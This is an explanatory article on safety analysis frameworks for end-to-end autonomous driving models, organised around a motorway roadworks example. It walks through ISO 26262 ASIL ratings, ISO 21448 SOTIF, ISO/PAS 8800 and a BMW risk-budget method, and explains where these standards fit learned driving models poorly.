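# Safety analysis frameworks for end-to-end autonomous driving models

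## End-to-end driving models and what a hazard analysis does

An end-to-end driving model is a learned system trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. In a hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a vehicle could hurt someone, what could cause that, and what the design must do to prevent it, all before the vehicle reaches the public. Engineers developed these methods long before end-to-end models, for machines made of specified parts such as brakes and airbag controllers. A network of learned weights has no comparable list of parts, and it is an open question which of the older methods still produce usable results for such a network.

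The example throughout is a car driving itself on a motorway towards roadworks that close its lane. Signs announce the closure, and a slanting row of cones narrows the lane to nothing, but the car does not leave the lane. At 120 km/h it covers 33 metres every second, so if the first sign is 300 metres before the cones, the car has nine seconds to change lanes or stop.

### From separate stages to joint training

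In a conventional driving stack, separate programs run in sequence and pass on results that a person can read. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to identify the lanes and list objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction adds each road user's likely path. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering and braking. At the roadworks, perception should output the cones, prediction should output that the lorry in the next lane will hold its speed, and planning should pick the gap behind the lorry. If the car stays in its lane, an engineer can look in the log for the stage that went wrong.

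The weakness of this design is its interfaces. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors accumulate across them. If perception places the cones one lane too far to the right, the planner receives a clear lane and cannot check the original image. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that hand-written interfaces and rules often fail in complex or rare situations.

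An end-to-end model replaces the sequence with one differentiable system, which means the training software can calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the final path. The software can then use errors in the path to adjust every layer, back to the one that receives the pixels. ALVINN, an early neural network for steering, and Nvidia's later DAVE-2 worked this way, each using a single network to produce control commands directly. According to Xu and colleagues, both coped poorly with rare events and unfamiliar surroundings.

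Designs have since divided into two types, which *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls monolithic and modular. A monolithic model is one network with no defined internal stages. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a research model that takes a camera image, some vehicle measurements and a high-level command, and produces a driving action. A modular model has recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning, all trained together to improve the final path. UniAD, a widely cited research model from 2023, is modular.

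A modular model gives a safety engineer more to inspect than a monolithic one. When a monolithic model drives into the roadworks, the engineer has only an image and a path to examine, whereas a modular model also produces an object list or a map. These intermediate results may explain less about the path than they would in a conventional stack, because jointly trained stages can also exchange embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers with no defined meaning. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has built its system this way. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes embeddings as the main interface between components, with objects and road layout as additional outputs. In this design, the cones can appear correctly in the object list while the path still runs through them.

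The form of the final output also affects how well other software can check it. Hu and colleagues list several forms: a series of future positions, a speed and curvature profile over the next few seconds, or the steering angle, throttle and brake values for this instant. Other software can compare a planned path with the positions of the cones before the car follows it, but a steering angle alone gives that software far less information to check.

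### How the models learn

Training usually begins with imitation. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which engineers record sensor data x and the path a that a human driver took. They then adjust the model's weights so that its path f(x) is close to the human's, for instance by minimising the sum of ‖f(x) − a‖² over all recorded moments. The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to write down what good driving is.

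The recordings also limit what the model can learn. Human drivers leave a closed lane early, so the data contain very few moments in which a car is still in that lane 20 metres from the cones. A model that is a few seconds late in changing lanes is then in a situation its training barely covered, and its next error is likely to be larger. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and Xu and colleagues describe how such errors compound. One remedy is DAgger, in which the model drives into new situations and an expert supplies the correct action for each. Hu and colleagues name a further weakness, causal confusion. A model may learn to change lanes at roadworks because the cars ahead do so, and then fail to change lanes at the same cones on an empty road at night.

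Reinforcement learning lets the model drive and scores the result. Engineers write a reward formula, with points for things such as progress and penalties for collisions and harsh braking, and training raises the expected total over a whole drive. This suits the roadworks, where the benefit of an early lane change comes several seconds after the decision. But the method often needs millions of interactions, many of them crashes, so most of this training happens in simulation. Waymo trains its driver this way, and RAD, a 2025 research model, learns inside photorealistic reconstructions of real streets while imitation keeps its behaviour close to human driving. Xu and colleagues see two persistent difficulties. The reward combines safety, comfort and legality into one number, and a policy that works in simulation may perform worse on a real road. They recommend using imitation to teach normal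 driving and reinforcement to refine it.

Simulation also lets engineers test a model in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they compare the model's planned path with a recorded drive, and the other traffic moves as recorded, whatever the model plans. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives the simulated car, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. A planner that drifts towards traffic cones by a few centimetres per second can look acceptable in open-loop evaluation and still hit them in closed-loop evaluation.

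### Models that take in language

A vision-language-action model adds a large model trained on images and text. Hu and colleagues write the general form as a = H(F(x)). The input x contains camera images and often other data, such as lidar points, the car's speed or an instruction in words. The vision-language model F merges these inputs into one internal representation, and the action head H turns that representation into a path or a command. The head may write the action as text, calculate positions directly, choose among candidate paths, or generate a path by refining random noise.

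Developers hope that general knowledge from the web will help in situations that driving data rarely contain. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the lane beside it may be clear but the sensible course is to turn around. Large models are slow, and a car needs a new decision many times a second, so dual-system designs let the language model reason slowly and leave the path to a faster planner. Hu and colleagues also say it is an advantage that these models can explain their decisions in words. These explanations are of some use to an investigator, but they are another output of the network, and nothing in the design guarantees that they match the computation that produced the path.

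### Who is watching the road

The consequences of a failure at the roadworks depend on whether a person is supervising. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
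| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and intervenes at any moment |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Performs the whole task under set conditions and reaches a safe stop unaided | Nothing |
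| 5 | Full driving automation | Performs the whole task wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the product is driver assistance, and the human is supposed to notice and steer if the car heads for the cones. A hazard analysis therefore has to consider how attentive people remain after an hour of uneventful driving. From Level 3 up, the product is automated driving and nobody supervises it, although at Level 3 the system may still alert the human to take over. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes this boundary as the point where the driver stops being the fallback. The car must then leave the lane or stop by itself, and a system that has not detected the closure will not alert anyone.

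The "set conditions" in the table are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the maker has designed the system to drive. Roadworks are a borderline case. If the maker includes them in the ODD, it must show that the car handles them. If it excludes them, the car has to recognise a closure early enough to stay out of it.

### Systems in use in late 2026

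Tesla sells its end-to-end system, Full Self-Driving, to car owners as driver assistance and uses the same kind of model in its small Robotaxi service. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the service covered parts of six US metropolitan areas and had reached nearly 2 million unsupervised miles in total. It keeps to low-speed routes and largely avoids motorways, and in the San Francisco Bay Area every car still carries a safety driver. Tesla aims to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, at first only within the Robotaxi zones. A Tesla that meets roadworks on a motorway today therefore nearly always has a human at the wheel who is responsible for the driving.

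Wayve, a British company, supplies an end-to-end model called AI Driver to car makers. On 3 September 2026, it opened supervised rides to Uber customers in London (Wayve, 2026), with drivers still on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). Later that month, Mercedes-Benz agreed to build the model into its cars within two years. Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, counts this as Wayve's third production deal for consumer cars in nine months. Mercedes calls the product driving assistance, but the announcement gives no SAE level (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*), so an outsider cannot tell whether the driver or the model is meant to react to the cones.

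Waymo has by far the most driverless experience of the three, with more than 200 million miles by its own count in August 2026. Its place among end-to-end systems is disputed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns against "pure" end-to-end models, which go straight from pixels to steering, because engineers can hardly trace how they reach a decision. Waymo has a commercial interest in that warning, since its rivals also rely on end-to-end learning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a model trained end to end controls Waymo's own commercial fleet. By the definitions above, Waymo runs a modular end-to-end model. The company supplements it with detailed maps, lidar and radar, and a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path and can block it.

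Vision-language-action models are mostly still in research. Waymo's EMMA, built on Google's Gemini, uses camera images to predict paths, objects and road layout, but its developers reported weak spatial reasoning and a need for a lot of computing power. Waymo's current vehicles use a language model in a narrower role, to provide hints about unusual scenes.

### Harm, hazard and risk

In safety engineering, harm is injury to people. A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm in unfavourable surroundings. In the example, the hazard is that the car is driving towards a closed lane. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The hazard is the same whether the closed lane is empty or has a crew working behind the cones, but the risk is much higher with the crew there.

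A hazard describes the state of the vehicle without specifying the cause. A car driving towards a closed lane is the same hazard whether a camera has failed or the network has misread the scene, so an analyst can name it before anyone understands the network. Kou and colleagues needed only six hazards for a motorway driving function, including failing to keep the correct lane position and operating outside the ODD. They link these hazards to "losses", which include harm as well as damaged vehicles, traffic violations and the erosion of users' trust.

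A hazard analysis starts with a description of what the system should do, its ODD, a diagram of its structure and a list of the outcomes to avoid. It produces a list of hazards, the possible causes of each, and safety requirements that would prevent or contain them. Many analyses also rate the risk, which car makers do in a step called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). In the roadworks example, one requirement might be that the car leaves the closed lane or stops before it reaches the first cone. A test team can check that on a track without examining the network's internals. The list of causes is harder to produce, and the methods differ in how they do it.

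### Starting from parts or starting from control

One family of methods looks at how things fail. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part can fail and follows the consequences upwards. A fault tree works down from the unwanted event to combinations of basic failures. At the roadworks, both would identify a dirty lens, a computer that restarts or a jammed steering motor. Kou and colleagues also place the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in this family. It fits only loosely, because its guide words, such as "no" or "late", apply to what a function delivers and do not require anything to be broken.

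System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats the car as a controller that issues commands and receives feedback. The analyst first looks for ways a command could be unsafe in context. A command to change lanes, for example, may never come, may come while a lorry is alongside or two seconds too late, or may end before the car has fully left the lane. The analyst then looks for causes, which need not be faults. The car industry treats hazards that arise even though every part works as built under the heading of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Kou and colleagues rate STPA well above fault trees and FMEA at finding these hazards. The ratings are their own judgement, in a paper that proposes an extension of STPA, but they are consistent with how the methods work, because a method that lists failed parts will not list a hazard in which no part failed.

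The roadworks hazard has occurred on real roads. On 18 May 2026, seven driverless Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into motorway lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, mentions no broken component. According to the report, the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards, did not recognise the roadworks, or both. The remedy was new software and operational changes.

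It matters to an analyst whether the model failed to recognise the roadworks, gave them too little weight, or both. In a conventional stack, the first would be a perception failure and the second a planning failure, with separate requirements and probably separate teams. In a jointly trained model, the same weights may contribute to both, and no line of code specifies the priority that turned out to be wrong. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain more generally in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that a learned system takes its behaviour from data without an explicit model of how inputs relate to outputs, so engineers cannot directly apply analytical methods that presuppose such a model.

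## What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shape most safety analysis in the car industry. ISO 26262, published in 2011 with a second edition in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. Neither standard lists its assumptions, but an engineer can see them by following the required steps for a particular hazard, such as the car driving towards a closed motorway lane.

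### Rating the roadworks hazard

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the concept phase, which consists of an item definition, the HARA and a functional safety concept. In the item definition, engineers describe the function under analysis, its ODD and the systems it connects to. Omissions here matter later because ISO 26262 covers only deviations from the intended function and assumes that function is safe. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system and use potholes as an example. If the item definition contains no requirement about bad road surfaces, the analysis never produces a safety requirement for them. By the same logic, if the item definition doesn't require the car to respond to lane closures, driving into one is not a malfunction.

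The HARA combines a hazard with a driving situation to form a hazardous event. In the example, the car keeps driving towards a closed lane at 120 km/h while a crew works behind the cones. Analysts grade the event in three ways:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (the situation is very unlikely) to E4 (highly likely).
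- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Hitting a road crew at motorway speed is clearly severity class S3. Drivers meet lane closures regularly but not on most trips, which suggests exposure class E3. If nobody can intervene in time, the controllability class is C3.

A table in the standard converts these grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strictly engineers must meet the resulting requirement. ASIL A is the most lenient and ASIL D the strictest. Events below A receive the label QM, for quality management, and need only ordinary quality processes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table. If S, E and C are each at least 1, their sum determines the result. A sum of 10 gives ASIL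 D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The roadworks event scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so it is ASIL C.

| Judgement about the roadworks event | S | E | C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver can easily take over, and closures are rare | 3 | 2 | 1 | QM |
| An attentive driver can normally take over in time | 3 | 3 | 2 | ASIL B |
| Nobody can take over | 3 | 3 | 3 | ASIL C |
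| Nobody can take over, and the car meets closures very often | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |

The hazard is the same in every row, so the ratings range from QM to ASIL D only because of different judgements about the human and how often the car meets roadworks.

Without a driver, the analyst can no longer justify C2, and the rating returns to ASIL C. According to Werling and colleagues, controllability may consider only the reactions of the driver or other people in traffic, and a crew behind cones can do little about a car arriving at that speed. Exposure can rise too, and the ASIL generally increases with the hours a vehicle drives each year. In one of the BMW examples, a partly blocked lane occurs once in 50 hours of driving. A private car driven 400 hours a year would encounter it eight times, and a robotaxi driven 4,000 hours would encounter it 80 times.

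Without a driver to take over, the car also cannot respond to a failure by switching off. Shutting down at motorway speed creates a new hazard, so enough of the system has to keep working to bring the car to a safe stop.

Werling and colleagues show that the analysis is much easier for driver assistance. A lane-keeping system that suddenly applied extreme steering torque would overpower the driver, so this hazard needs an ASIL D safeguard. A simple torque limit is enough, and it requires no understanding of the road. The remaining errors are gentle enough for the driver to correct and are usually rated QM. At Level 3 and above, the hazards can no longer be divided this way, and every component that helps the car notice and react to danger, including the learned ones, must meet strict safety requirements.

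### Dividing a safety goal among the parts

The HARA ends with a safety goal for each hazardous event. For the roadworks, the goal could be "The car shall leave a closed lane or stop before the first cone", with a rating of ASIL C. Engineers then divide the goal into requirements for the parts of the system, and each requirement inherits the ASIL.

In a conventional stack, dividing the safety goal into requirements for each part is mostly arithmetic. A car at 120 km/h that takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 172 metres to stop. Perception might therefore have to report a closed lane from at least 180 metres away, planning might have to reject every path that crosses the cones marking it, and the brakes would have to deliver 4 m/s². Separate teams can build and test these parts. If every part meets its requirements and the division was correct, the car meets the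 safety goal.

High ASILs are expensive to meet, but ISO 26262 lets developers lower them through decomposition, which splits a requirement between two redundant parts. Two ASIL B parts can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement, and an ASIL B part and an ASIL A part can together satisfy an ASIL C requirement. One part can also keep the full rating while the other is rated QM. This last split is attractive for a car with a neural planner, because a small conventional checker could have the full ASIL while the network has none.

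Decomposition depends on the parts failing independently. Werling and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three sensors, where the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. From these results the paper estimates failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

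p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 90,000. To support the same figure by testing the whole system as a black box, engineers would need around 100,000 encounters without a miss.

A small dependence between sensor failures removes most of this gain. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, low sun blinds two of the sensors at the same time. The system then fails about ten times as often as the formula predicts. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal it.

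ISO 26262 also requires each redundant part to meet the original requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues concluded that their sensor channels did not, because each one occasionally misses an object. They therefore kept the original ASIL for every channel. The same condition would apply to a neural planner with a checker. If the checker blocks collisions with vehicles but does not recognise cones, it cannot meet the roadworks requirement by itself, and the planner keeps its original ASIL.

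### What the software rules expect

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* governs software and follows the V-model, a development sequence usually drawn as a letter V. On the left side, engineers refine safety requirements into an architecture and then into small units of code. On the right, they verify the units, then the integrated software, then the software on its target hardware, each against the matching specification on the left.

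The standard recommends methods according to the ASIL, with "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for neither. Low complexity and strong typing, which stops a program from mixing up kinds of data, are highly recommended at every level. Defensive techniques, such as checking that a divisor is not zero before dividing, are recommended for ASIL A and B and highly recommended for C and D. The programming language must have an unambiguous definition and support modularity. Developers can replace a listed method if they justify the substitute. Part 6 therefore does not strictly exclude neural networks, but it gives developers little help in judging ten million learned weights.

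Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined this mismatch early, using the first edition of the standard. They found that machine learning affected five areas, including hazards and faults. Capable driver assistance can make drivers complacent, which is a hazard even without a malfunction. The learning process also adds new kinds of fault, for instance in the training data. They thought the existing failure analysis still applied, because a faulty network fails as most software does, by producing a wrong output.

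Training data caused a deeper problem. The left side of the V presupposes a full specification of each component, but developers train a network on examples instead, and these are always incomplete. Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully specify a task such as recognising a pedestrian. Lane closures raise the same doubt, because road crews mark them with cones, barrels, barriers, arrow boards or a person waving a flag. Salay and colleagues proposed relaxing the requirement for a complete specification for such tasks and using partial rules where possible, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" over nine feet tall. They expected that more training data alone would not lower the error rate enough for high ASILs, and they called for redundancy or a fixed envelope of safe behaviour.

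One analysis of ISO 26262 examined the standard's 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual units. It found that about 40% of the unit techniques, such as a ban on reusing variable names, had no meaning for a learned component. Others carried over well, including fault injection, in which a tester breaks connections in the network or changes its weights at random. These results are favourable to machine learning because the analysis assumes that learned components sit inside an architecture that people have programmed.

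End-to-end models do not fit that assumption. Salay and colleagues argued that Nvidia's camera-to-steering network has no units in the usual sense. Some parts of it may have recognisable functions, but these parts emerge during training, and a slightly different training set can rearrange them arbitrarily. They therefore advised ISO to allow machine learning only at component level. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through each requirement in Part 6 and proposed adaptations and additions for supervised learning. It described the understanding of safe machine learning as "still in its infancy".

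The advice is now nine years old, and Tesla and Wayve both supply end-to-end models for cars on public roads. ISO 26262 has changed more slowly. ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2018 software part in 2024, so it remains current, although a revision is under way. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot, running into January 2027, on drafts of the third edition, including *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL expected publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics for an update. The scope of the draft Part 8 still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it, so that question remains with ISO 21448.

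### Hazards without a fault

A SOTIF analysis under ISO 21448 identifies functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a system's specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when the system has no fault. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that makes such a limit lead to hazardous behaviour.

Suppose the car recognises a row of cones reliably only when it can see at least four of them. This is a performance insufficiency, and it usually does no harm. The triggering condition could be a lorry that hides all but two cones until the car is 60 metres away, which leaves less than two seconds at 120 km/h. An insufficiency of specification would be a missing rule for what the car should do when the cones and the painted lane markings conflict. The Waymo recall over closed motorway lanes also fits this pattern.

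ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the numbered areas; the roadworks examples below are illustrations.

| Area | Scenarios | Roadworks example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Cones in daylight, and the car changes lanes in every test |
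| 2 | Known, hazardous | A lorry hides the cones, and tests show that the car brakes too late |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A style of barrier that nobody has tested and the car does not recognise |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An untested layout that the car would handle correctly |

The goal is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. For the hidden cones in area 2, engineers could improve the sensors, add a redundant one, make the car keep a larger gap behind lorries or remove roadworks from the ODD. Area 3 is harder because nobody can list the scenarios in it. Developers search for them with varied tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Every hazardous scenario they find moves to area 2, where they can work on it. After release, they continue the search by monitoring the fleet.

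Since some of area 3 will always remain, developers need to decide how much risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles behind such acceptance criteria. GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", compares a new system with the one it replaces. A positive risk balance means that the system lowers average risk compared with human driving. ALARP requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, limits what a new technology may add to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate in the population. Werling and colleagues calculate this limit as one-twentieth of 2 deaths per 10,000 people per year, which is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for someone who drives 400 hours a year.

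These numbers are hard to test. Werling and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a developer would need about 20 million hours of driving without such an injury. A thousand cars driving day and night would take more than two years, and they would have to run the same software throughout.

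### From a risk target to component targets

Developers could avoid much of the testing by dividing the target for the whole vehicle into smaller targets for its components. ISO 21448 suggests this for Level 3 and above, but Werling and colleagues complain that it "stays vague on how to accomplish that" and only mentions the statistical methods developers would need. They add that ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in vehicles, assumes the division has already been done.

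The BMW paper also contains a reply to this criticism, in the form of a worked method. Its example is a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the BMW's path. The risk is the product of four factors: how often the situation occurs, how often the car fails to react, how often that leads to a collision, and how often the collision is fatal. Werling and colleagues set the values at 0.02 per hour for the situation, 1 for the collision and 0.1 for a death. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, the permitted probability p of failing to react follows from

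0.02 × p × 1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹, so p = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The car may therefore miss at most one such vehicle in two million. Under ISO 26262, the same event is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives only ASIL B. ASIL B sets how rigorously the team must work, but not the miss rate it must achieve.

Testing the complete system would take about two million encounters without a failure, so BMW's engineers use three channels based on camera, radar and lidar. The car makes an emergency stop when at least two of them request it. For each channel, the engineers measure how late it detects the obstacle, as a distance, and treat this as a random variable. They then simulate 100,000 encounters. In the example, the first result was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the risk budget for all scenarios together. Speed was the main cause in the simulation. The engineers then limited how much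 faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which brought the risk within the budget.

This is a serious answer, and BMW used the framework for a system it sells. However, the numbers are illustrative, and the product operates only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified product definition, the car hands over to the driver before construction sites, so the roadworks problem does not arise. The method also needs separate channels whose errors engineers can measure and then combine. A monolithic end-to-end model has one input side and one output, so a developer would again need two million encounters to measure how often it misses a blocked lane. Separate channels around the model would help, and BMW does something close to this. A "comfort channel" handles normal driving and has no safety-critical role in the simplified design, while the three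 simpler channels provide the emergency braking.

### Hazards from components with no ASIL

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm write that many companies assume a component with a QM rating cannot create a SOTIF hazard, and so leave it out of the analysis. Their counterexample is a Level 2 feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception component determines whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes an ordinary road beside the motorway for the motorway, the feature offers hands-off driving on a road it cannot handle, and the driver may accept.

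The HARA rates this event S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and therefore gives QM. The driver is responsible for checking the road, so ISO 26262 requires nothing further. The SOTIF analysis uses the same severity and controllability ratings, but ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever both are above zero. The paper assumes that this risk is too high in the example and derives new requirements. One requires at least 99% accuracy in telling suitable roads from unsuitable ones, and another requires the car to request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if its confidence falls below 0.80.

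ISO 21448 thus already addresses the criticism, and Abbaspour and colleagues themselves describe the belief that QM parts are harmless as a misunderstanding. Their complaint is about companies that stop after the HARA, and it is based on a constructed case rather than evidence of how often such components cause harm. The warning is still useful for end-to-end driving assistance. If a team judges that drivers can easily take over and that closures are rare, the team would rate the roadworks event as QM, and that label would then apply to the network that does all the driving.

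### Five assumptions

Both standards assume that behaviour can be specified in advance. ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning as a departure from the design intent, and its software part requires engineers to verify each unit against a specification. ISO 21448 allows for gaps in the specification, which it treats as a source of hazards, but someone still has to state what safe behaviour would be. The developer of an end-to-end model can write a requirement for the vehicle, such as "leave a closed lane before the first cone", but only examples and a training objective connect that requirement to the model's weights. If the examples include few lane closures marked with barrels, no document records that gap.

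Both standards assume that the system divides into parts with their own requirements. ISO 26262's rules on ASIL inheritance and modularity and ISO 21448's component targets all need parts that engineers can name and test separately. A monolithic model has no such parts, while a modular one has stages that may exchange embeddings. If they do, the perception stage can pass its own test on traffic cones while the planner uses some other signal.

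**Backup parts fail independently.** ASIL decomposition requires this, and the three-sensor calculation shows how much of the benefit is lost when even a small share of failures overlap. A checker for an end-to-end model often needs to know where the cones are. If it gets their positions from the model's own network, or from another network trained on the same recordings, one unfamiliar barrier can make both the model and the checker fail. Running them on separate computers does not prevent this, and only tests can show how often they fail together.

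**Dangerous situations can be found before release.** A HARA requires a list of driving situations, and under ISO 21448 developers must shrink area 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither requires a complete search. Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that can be called complete, even for a traffic-jam system. But developers of conventional systems can at least start from known limits, such as a radar's range, and work out which situations would expose them. Causal confusion in an end-to-end model prevents this, because engineers who don't know which cue the model relies on can't tell in which situations that cue would be missing.

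**ISO 26262 assumes that evidence about one version holds for the next.** It lets engineers adapt the safety work to the size of a change and use a component's service record to argue that it is safe, which the standard calls a "proven in use" argument. With ordinary software, a team that edits the braking code can trace which other units depend on it and repeat the affected tests. Retraining an end-to-end model to recognise barrels can alter any of its weights, including those it used to handle cones correctly. Salay and colleagues pointed out that even training on the same data can produce a structurally different network. The developer can repeat every old test on the new version, but the millions of hours that customers drove with the previous version are much weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

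## What newer standards and approval rules add

Developers can use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to derive a safety requirement for a learned component, but these standards offer little help in showing that the component meets it. ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to fill this gap with guidance on the AI system, from its training data to its retraining. ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 and new rules from the UN and China deal with the argument that the whole vehicle is safe.

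### The AI safety lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a format for guidance that an industry needs before a full standard is ready. It applies to any AI method and any vehicle function, so it covers end-to-end models. It sets no detailed requirements for the product or process, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Instead, developers build an assurance argument for their own project, with evidence for each claim about the AI system.

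The lifecycle begins with the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis assigns to the AI system. Developers refine these into testable requirements and define the input space, meaning the conditions and data the system must handle. They then choose a type of model and an architecture around it, write requirements for the datasets and look for gaps in the data. Verification tests the trained model against its requirements, and validation checks that it performs its function inside the vehicle. In a safety analysis, developers look for remaining errors and their causes, partly by studying the test results. After release, they collect field data, re-evaluate the safety argument periodically and, if they retrain the model, validate and approve it again. If they find a problem at any step, they may have to return to an earlier one.

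ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard such as ISO/TS 5083. A hazard such as "driving towards a closed lane" must therefore be identified in that work before the AI lifecycle starts.

The requirements for looking inside the network are also mild. Developers must analyse the AI system's outputs, but they must analyse its architectural elements only "where reasonably practicable". The developer of a monolithic model could argue that only the outputs can practicably be analysed. An annex does discuss how to identify software units within neural networks, which Salay and colleagues doubted was possible for a camera-to-steering network.

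### A stop-sign detector from requirement to test

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the lifecycle to a single component, which finds stop signs in camera images. The component passes the signs to an object database, which tracks them over time, and a separate component decides what the car does. Hawkins wrote the example for BSI, the British standards body, as an illustration that covers only some of the requirements.

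The vehicle-level analysis sets the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this limit with the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to derive three requirements:

- When a stop sign is within 80 metres, the component must detect it in 95% of frames.
- When there is no stop sign, the component must report none in more than 99% of frames.
- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

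These error rates are safe only because other components compensate for the errors. At ten frames per second, a 1% error rate would allow about six false stop sign detections a minute, which later stages have to filter out by comparing frames. Missed signs are harder to correct this way because they tend to occur in consecutive frames. A branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

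Engineers then convert the three requirements into a score they can use during training. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The score must be at least 0.90. Engineers must still justify that threshold, because the score measures overlap between boxes in an image, while the third requirement is in metres on the road.

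The model must also reach 0.90 across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These six conditions have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the data must represent every viable one. The example dataset contains about 52,000 images in 43 sign classes, or about 30 images per combination and fewer than one per class in each combination. The images come from Germany but the car is for the UK, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not use. Heavy rain is too rare in the data, so they add synthetic images, some from generative AI.

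Hawkins trains the car's network by fine-tuning one from an autonomous truck, which saves time and computing power. However, the truck's safety evidence does not carry over to the car, because fine-tuning makes earlier validation obsolete, as Ullrich and colleagues point out.

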